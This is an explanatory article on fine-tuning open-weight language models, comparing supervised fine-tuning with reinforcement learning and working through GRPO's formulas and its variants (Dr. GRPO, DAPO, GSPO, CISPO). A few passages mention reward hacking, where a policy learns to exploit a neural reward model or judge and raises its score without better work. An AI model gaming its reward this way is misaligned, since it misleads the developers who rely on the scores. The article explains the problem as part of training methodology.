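# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of open-weight language models with GRPO and LLM judges, compared with supervised fine-tuning

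## Open-weight models and the two ways of fine-tuning them

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model a little further so that it does a particular job better. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer has released its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) for download. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. In SFT, the trainer supplies example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a second language model, called an LLM judge. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and adjusts the parameters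 according to how their scores compare.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models, it works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and it predicts the next token from the ones before. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might put 95% on "Paris" and spread the rest thinly over tens of thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so an answer grows one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

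$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In language-model fine-tuning, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

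The first phase of training, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues text without necessarily answering anything. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, since a list of quiz questions is a likely piece of web text. Both kinds of fine-tuning shift probability away from continuations like that and towards answers somebody wants.

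### What open weights allow

The user of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers, pays the developer's price, and can fine-tune only in the ways the developer offers. Someone who has a model's weights can use any training method and run the result on their own machines, so confidential text need not be sent to another company. They also control the running cost by choosing the model's size, the hardware, the numerical precision and the number of requests to process together. Self-hosting is not necessarily cheap, because a graphics processor costs as much to own when idle as when busy.

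Medical records are an obvious case for private hosting. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) adapted LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, to write clinical notes by training less than 1% of its weights.

Training so few parameters saves memory. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and for each one the training software has to store a gradient (the direction in which to change it) and running averages, often at higher precision than the parameter itself. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

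The usual way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. A square matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million entries. At rank 8, the rank used in the clinical-notes work, $A$ and $B$ together have 81,920 entries, or one for every 320 in the original. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model is identical to the original. Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, $\alpha/r$, which lets the trainer change the rank without retuning all the other settings.

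Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, they had to store 35 megabytes for each new task instead of a 350-gigabyte copy of the model. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, and the model runs exactly as fast as before. One can also keep the added matrices (the adapter) separate. Thinking Machines points out that one server can then hold a single base model and many adapters, and process requests for all of them in the same batch. This matters a good deal to an organisation with twenty small tasks and one machine.

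Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. In SFT, the two methods performed equally well on small and medium datasets, but LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company explains this by comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the size of the adapter. A reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while even the rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

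For this result, LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It did clearly worse when applied only to the attention matrices (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another), where Hu and colleagues had put it. The reinforcement learning tests all used mathematics with checkable answers. The argument probably extends to judged tasks, because a judge's graded score carries more than one bit but still far less information than a page of example text, though these experiments did not test that. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that even when the two methods produce models with equal scores, they leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

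### Supervised fine-tuning: imitate this answer

Suppose a shop wants a model to handle this prompt: "Write a two-sentence reply to a customer whose parcel is a week late." For SFT the shop has to supply a reply, such as "I am sorry that your parcel is late. I have asked the courier to trace it and will write to you again by Thursday." A member of staff may have written it, or a stronger model. Training then minimises a loss, a number that is lower the better the model does. Writing $z$ for the example answer and $z_t$ for its token at position $t$, the loss is

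$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,z)} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|z|} -\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

SFT penalizes the model on each token of each example answer. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token after seeing the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. It is about 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9, about 2.3 for one given 0.1, and much larger for one given a probability near zero. Pretraining uses the same loss. According to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's textbook, the difference is that in SFT, trainers mask the prompt, so the model learns to produce replies rather than predict prompts.

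The formula gives every token the same weight, so "Thursday" counts no more than "the", although a customer would be annoyed by a wrong day and not by a missing article. The formula also uses only the example's text. Even if the model could have given an equally good reply in different words, the loss pulls it towards the example's wording.

### Reinforcement learning: score what the model writes

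For reinforcement learning the shop needs the same prompt and no reply at all. What it needs is a way of scoring replies. The policy writes one, or eight, or sixty-four; each complete answer is a rollout, and each rollout gets a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number. The goal is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

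This is the average score of the model's answers, taken over prompts $x$ drawn from the dataset $D$ and over all the answers the model might give, each weighted by its probability. If the model had only three possible replies to the parcel prompt, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the expected reward would be 0.37. Keeping the same replies but shifting their probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 raises it to 0.69. Real models have far too many possible answers to list, so training software estimates the average from a sample.

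The formula replaces the example answer $z$ with $y \sim \pi_\theta$, which is text sampled from the model being trained. Practitioners call this on-policy training, and the text the model learns from changes as the model changes. The method can only strengthen answers the model already produces at least occasionally, because an answer that is never sampled never gets a score.

Training can use a score to make good answers more likely, even though the score does not show how to improve them. Calculus gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make a particular rollout more probable. The update multiplies that direction by a number for how good the rollout was, so the rollout becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning*). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, uses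 this to describe SFT and GRPO in one framework. In SFT the multiplier is always 1 and the text comes from a fixed dataset. In GRPO the text comes from the current policy, and the multiplier depends mainly on how a rollout's reward compares with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt, which make up its group.

Trainers commonly subtract a second term from the objective, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from learning to produce strange text that happens to score well.

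### Three places a reward can come from

The formula takes the reward as given. In practice somebody has to build it, and there are three common ways.

A reward that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To compute its rewards, software compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran its computer code against test cases. A second program checked that the model had put its reasoning between the proper markers. Such rewards are consistent and take little computation, but they cover only what a program can check. For example, a few lines of code can count the sentences in the parcel reply but can't distinguish an apology from an excuse.

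A reward model can learn the score from human preferences. The idea, in Lambert's words, is that it is "easy to judge which poem is better, but hard to write a masterpiece". People compare answers to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to give a higher number to the answer they preferred. In the standard formulation, the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

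$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of 1 point means that people should prefer the answer about 73% of the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of contractors they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time. So the reward was a noisy estimate of something on which people themselves often disagree.

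The third way is to use a prompted LLM judge, a language model with no special training for the task. It receives the prompt, the rollout and written instructions, for instance to give a score from 0 to 10 for whether the reply apologises and tells the customer what will happen next. Its score becomes the reward. The shop can change what the training rewards by editing the instructions, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons and another round of training. However, the judge requires one more run of a language model for every rollout, and any mistakes or biases it has affect the reward.

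The distinction between a reward model and a judge is blurry. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the order of the two answers chosen at random. For mathematics and code, the company chose not to use any neural reward model because, it said, policies learn to exploit them in large training runs. This exploitation, called reward hacking, raises the reward without improving the work. A prompted judge is also a neural network, so the same concern applies to it.

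### From InstructGPT to specialist teachers

The pattern for this kind of training goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained in three steps: SFT on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors; training a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts; and reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO needs an extra network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer is going. In 2024 Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, which replaces that network with the average reward of the group; their rewards still came from a trained reward model. A year later, for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek applied GRPO with program-computed rewards directly to a base model, without any SFT. The result reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the final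 model the company alternated the two methods: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning, SFT on a dataset that included the model's own filtered answers, and more reinforcement learning. By 2026 many developers had begun to train several specialists and merge them because, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, reinforcement learning can make a model excellent at one skill, while users want one model with all of them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes general SFT, then reinforcement learning of a separate teacher for each domain, then distillation, in which a single student writes answers and is corrected using the teachers' token probabilities. The developers of Solar Open 2 merged twelve specialists this way (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), and the developers of Motif 3 merged seven, six of them trained with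 GRPO (*Motif 3*, 2026). For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft instead combined three specialists by SFT on their written-out solutions, then finished with another round of reinforcement learning (Lambert and Timbers, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, 2026).

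## How GRPO turns a group of scored answers into an update

The shop's prompt asks for a two-sentence reply to a customer whose parcel is a week late. Suppose a program scores a reply 1 if it has exactly two sentences and 0 otherwise. GRPO samples several replies to this prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the reply's advantage, which training applies as a multiplier to every token of the reply. Two other parts of the formula limit how much the policy can change.

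### Eight answers and a right-or-wrong reward

For a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight replies and only one has two sentences. The mean reward is 0.125, so the good reply is 0.875 above it and each of the others is 0.125 below. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by seven rather than eight, is 0.354. The good reply gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354 = 2.47, and each bad one gets −0.35.

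| Correct replies out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct reply | Advantage of each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

A correct reply gets a larger advantage when fewer replies in its group are correct. When six of the eight replies are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only 0.54, and the update pushes each wrong reply down more strongly than it pushes each correct one up.

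If all eight replies to a prompt fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward then contributes no gradient, even though the trainer has generated and scored eight replies. The policy therefore learns nothing from a prompt it always fails, which is one reason to select prompts by difficulty. Equal rewards would also make the advantage formula divide zero by zero, but *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the divisor, which prevents this.

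The scale of the rewards also doesn't affect the advantages, so giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 changes nothing. If a judge scores seven replies at 7.0 and the eighth at 7.1, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it were the only correct one. Noise in a judge's scores can therefore cause a full-sized update.

### The full objective

GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every one of its tokens. In the reply that succeeded, "sorry" gets the same 2.47 as the marker that ended the text after two sentences, though only the marker had much to do with the reward. GRPO relies on averaging to correct for this. If a word appears equally often in good and bad replies, the updates push its probability both up and down, and over many groups these pushes roughly cancel.

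Trainers usually generate a large batch of rollouts, to make good use of the hardware, and then split it into smaller batches with an update after each, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, explain. From the second update onwards, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

$$w_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

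Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the rollouts. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since then. The complete objective, which training maximises, is

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}\Big)$$

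The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts $x$ from the dataset and over groups sampled from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. $J_i$ is an average over the $|y_i|$ tokens of rollout $i$, and the objective averages $J_i$ over the $G$ rollouts in the group.

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of the range, and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat above that, where the token contributes no further gradient from the reward. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors. If updates from other text have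 lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage, the gradient can still raise it.

The last term is the optional KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. Shao and colleagues estimate the divergence token by token:

$$k_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1$$

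where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one training started from. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The usual practice with PPO had been to subtract the penalty from the reward itself. Shao and colleagues moved it into the objective so that it would not complicate the advantages.

DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update from each batch. With a single update, every ratio is exactly 1 when the update is made, so clipping has no effect. Clipping became important, and caused problems, when later trainers made four or sixteen updates per batch.

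### The SFT gradient and the GRPO gradient

Shao and colleagues also write out the gradients of the two methods. For SFT, with an example answer $z$:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\right]$$

For GRPO, in the simple case of one update per batch, the gradient is the average of one term $g_i$ for each rollout:

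$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y_i \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{g_1 + \dots + g_G}{G}\right], \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\left(\hat{A}_i + \beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\Big)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

SFT and GRPO both use the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction that makes a token more likely. SFT's multiplier is always 1, so it pushes up every token of the example, and other answers lose probability only because the total has to stay at 1. GRPO's multiplier can be negative, so it can push down particular answers that the policy generated. In the group with six correct replies, the two incorrect ones each get a multiplier of −1.62 and become less likely.

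The term with $\beta$ pulls each token's probability back towards its value under the reference model. At Shao and colleagues' setting of 0.04, the term adds 0.04 for a token whose probability has halved and subtracts 0.02 for one whose probability has doubled. These amounts are small compared with advantages of 0.5 or 2.5. The pull becomes strong only when a token that was likely under the reference model has become very unlikely. If its probability has fallen to a hundredth of the reference value, the term adds about 4.

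Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls between SFT and GRPO. The trainer samples answers from a model and does SFT on the correct ones, so the multiplier is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It worked better when the answers came from the current policy than when they came from the starting model. GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, worked better than either version.

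### What GRPO drops from PPO

GRPO uses the same ratio and clipping as PPO and differs mainly in how it computes the advantage. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward of an unfinished answer. It then compares these predictions with the actual rewards to compute a separate advantage for each token. This can credit a token after which the predicted reward rises, even if the answer later goes wrong.

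The value model takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and has to be trained alongside it. Lambert counts four models in PPO with a learned reward: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes the value model. Setting $\beta$ to zero also removes the reference model, and computing the reward with a program removes the reward model, which leaves only the policy in memory. The value model is also difficult to train well. Shao and colleagues point out that usually only the last token of an answer gets a reward, and the value model has to learn predictions for every position from that one number.

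In return, GRPO needs more rollouts. Its baseline is the group's average score, which is unreliable with only two or three answers, so trainers often sample far more answers per prompt than with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. GRPO also uses one advantage for the whole answer instead of a separate one for each token. Asadulaev and colleagues offer an explanation of why this works even on long answers, where classical theory predicts it should fail because one wrong step among thousands of tokens may decide the result. In a language model, later tokens draw on the internal states at earlier ones, so the gradient carries back some information about how those earlier states affected the later text. They prove this for a simplified model in which text varies continuously, and bound the error for real, discrete tokens. The bound is tightest when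 the policy is nearly certain of each token, which is often true for grammar and common words but presumably less so at the decisive steps of an argument, where credit matters most.

### Dr. GRPO and the two divisors

The objective divides by the length of the answer and by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both divisions should be removed.

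Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.35, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. After the division by length, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.0035, and each token of the long one gets −0.00035. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, while short correct answers get a stronger push up. Over a training run, the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. *RL in Name Only* (2025) gives the same explanation and reports that repeated rounds of filtered SFT also produced longer outputs when the training used both wrong and right answers than when it used only right ones.

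Liu and colleagues argue that the faulty divisor may account for part of the steady growth in answer length that DeepSeek saw when it trained a base model with GRPO alone. Many people had taken that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and under ordinary GRPO its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising.

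Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same experiment, it kept length under control and made wrong answers on five benchmarks much shorter, with about the same accuracy. All five open-source PPO implementations they checked also divide by length, so the bias isn't limited to GRPO. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length.

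The mathematical case rests on one identity. Subtracting any baseline $B$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided $B$ does not depend on the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[B\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = B\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = B\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline therefore reduces noise without changing what the policy learns. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it depends slightly on the answer, but this only multiplies the advantage by a constant. In a group of eight, subtracting the mean of all eight rewards always gives 7/8 of the result of subtracting the mean of the other seven, as the older algorithm RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) does. The two divisors do change the objective, because they vary from answer to answer and from prompt to prompt.

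Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The standard deviation is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the division magnifies the advantages in those groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the result as larger advantages for very easy and very hard prompts than for evenly split ones. This is true of individual answers that differ from the rest of their group. A lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.47, while each correct answer in a group with four gets 0.94. But the absolute advantages across the whole group add up to about 5 with one success and 7.5 with four. Without the division the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division narrows the gap but does not reverse it. Whether this is a fault depends on what the trainer wants, since someone who cares most about hard prompts may welcome the extra weight. The case for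 leaving the division out seems stronger with a judge's graded scores, because the reply that scored 7.1 among seven at 7.0 would then get an advantage of 0.09 instead of 2.47.

### DAPO: clipping, averaging and wasted groups

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had other problems when they tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised the score to 50%.

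One problem was that the upper clipping limit soon made the policy stop exploring, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 may rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 may rise to 1.08, so the limit has no effect on it, because a probability can't exceed 1. Common continuations can therefore take over, while rare ones can hardly grow. DAPO keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for the lower limit but raises it to 0.28 for the upper one, which lets the token at 0.01 rise to 0.0128. The difference compounds over successive batches. A rare token that reaches the limit in ten successive batches rises from 1% to about 6% under the old limit and to about 12% under the new one. A larger $\varepsilon$ for the lower limit would have allowed the policy to drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

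DAPO also averages over all the tokens in the group instead of over each answer first, so every token has the same weight and a long answer counts for more than a short one. Long wrong answers therefore no longer get a smaller penalty per token. Dr. GRPO differs mainly in dividing by a constant instead of the group's total number of tokens. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats both methods as fixed rules of thumb and learns the weighting during training.

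DAPO uses dynamic sampling to replace groups that produce no gradient. As the policy improves, more prompts produce only correct answers, and a batch of 512 prompts may contain far fewer that contribute to the update. DAPO discards every group that is all right or all wrong and continues to sample until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that this requires extra computation. The DAPO team argues that in many systems the few longest answers determine how long generation takes anyway, and reports that its run reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling. With a judge that gives graded scores, exact ties are rare, so this filter would remove few groups and would leave in those whose score differences are only noise.

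The team added its changes one at a time, each on top of the ones before:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for answers near the length limit | 41 |
| Average over all tokens | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Two of the rows concern answers cut off at the length limit. Plain GRPO treated these as wrong, even when the reasoning was sound up to the cut. The team first left them out of the loss, then later added a penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit of 20,480. Together these changes account for 9 of the 20 points, more than the new clipping limit and the new averaging combined. Each change's measured gain depends on the order in which the changes were added, and dynamic sampling might have added less if it had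 come first.

### GSPO and CISPO: what to do with the ratio

The remaining two variants change the ratio $w_{i,t}$, which is an importance weight. Importance weights are a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that this works only when averaged over many samples, whereas GRPO has one sampled token at each position. They conclude that the token ratios don't correct for the difference between the distributions and instead add noise, which accumulates over long answers. They report training runs that collapsed and could not recover, even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint with new settings.

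The noise was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer were different after a single update. A token's probability could then jump for reasons unrelated to its reward. GRPO training of this model converged only when the team recorded which experts had been active during sampling and reused them in training, which took extra memory and communication.

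GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), Zheng and colleagues' alternative, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

A few tokens whose probabilities have changed sharply hardly move this number. GSPO uses or clips each answer as a whole, and the limits have to be very narrow. The team set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in its GRPO runs. An answer of 1,000 tokens that has become 1.65 times as likely overall has a ratio of about 1.0005, which is already above the upper limit. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster for the same computation, without the fixed choice of experts. The whole-answer ratio should also be less sensitive to small numerical differences between the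 sampling and training software.

The improvement is probably real, but the reason for it is uncertain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model of the same size using GSPO's clipping, with and without the importance weight. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that the improvement comes from discarding whole answers that have drifted too far, and that the weight is unnecessary. The narrow limits also support this, since multiplying a gradient by 1.0003 barely changes it. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio for the whole answer hides differences between its tokens, and that tight limits can slow learning.

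*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports the opposite problem, that clipping discards too much. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of course in reasoning, were rare in the base model. When one appeared in a good answer, the first update raised its probability so sharply that its ratio exceeded the clipping limit, so it contributed nothing to the rest of the sixteen rounds of updates on that batch. DAPO's higher limit did not help enough.

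MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), caps the weight and leaves the token in. Its objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(w_{i,t},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\big)\,\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

where "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the software treats the capped weight as a plain number when it differentiates. Suppose "Wait" has gone from 1% to 3%, a ratio of 3, in an answer with a positive advantage. Under GRPO its gradient is now zero. Under CISPO with a cap of 2, it still gets an upward push, with a weight of 2 instead of 3. Capping introduces a small bias, which MiniMax accepts in exchange for less noise. The formula also lacks GRPO's built-in stopping point, so only the cap and the learning rate restrain a token that gets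 the same push again and again. On Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO's own mathematics data, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many training steps.

Neither GSPO nor CISPO removes the standard deviation, and GSPO still divides by the length of the answer:

| Method | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Averages tokens over | Limits change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | each answer | clipping each token, same limit both ways |
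| Dr. GRPO | no | a constant | clipping each token, same limit both ways |
| DAPO | yes | the whole group | clipping each token, higher upper limit |
| GSPO | yes | each answer | clipping whole answers |
| CISPO | yes | the whole group | capping each token's weight |

### What current trainers and models use

Someone who selects "GRPO" in an open-source trainer today will probably not get Shao and colleagues' formula. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* states that its GRPO trainer does not divide by the length of each answer, because of Liu and colleagues' finding, and that $\beta$ is zero by default. In Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, the default loss is called "dapo", but the upper and lower clipping limits are equal by default and the division by the standard deviation remains. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page recommends averaging over all tokens and warns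 that the original averaging may be unstable for long reasoning. AReaL's *grpo series* page says that its default GRPO omits the division by length. The correction for length bias has thus become standard, but the token-level ratio and the division by the standard deviation mostly remain. Users can change them with a line or two of configuration. AReaL, for instance, can switch from GRPO to Dr. GRPO, GSPO or SAPO (Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization). SAPO is a method from the Qwen team that makes the clipping gradual, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) connects it with the Qwen3-VL models.

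The default of no KL penalty may not suit training with an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty because their reward came from a program that checked answers, and such a program is as accurate on unusual text as on ordinary text. They note that a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty helps keep the policy's output similar to that data. An LLM judge is more like a learned reward model in this respect.

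For open models, the Qwen team used GSPO to train Qwen3 in 2025, and the developers of Motif 3 still used GRPO for most of their specialists in 2026. Work on agents, which have long rollouts, has tended to use GSPO. *Glasseek* (2026) used it to train search agents, and *ACLArena* (2026) used it for every stage of agent training, on the grounds that noise in token ratios builds up over long runs. CISPO's capped weights have become a standard point of comparison for newer methods, as in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026). No variant has displaced the others, and the choice between them may matter less than their number suggests. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning at the largest scale as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, in which what the model learns depends mainly on the data.

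## What reinforcement learning adds to accuracy on the same prompts

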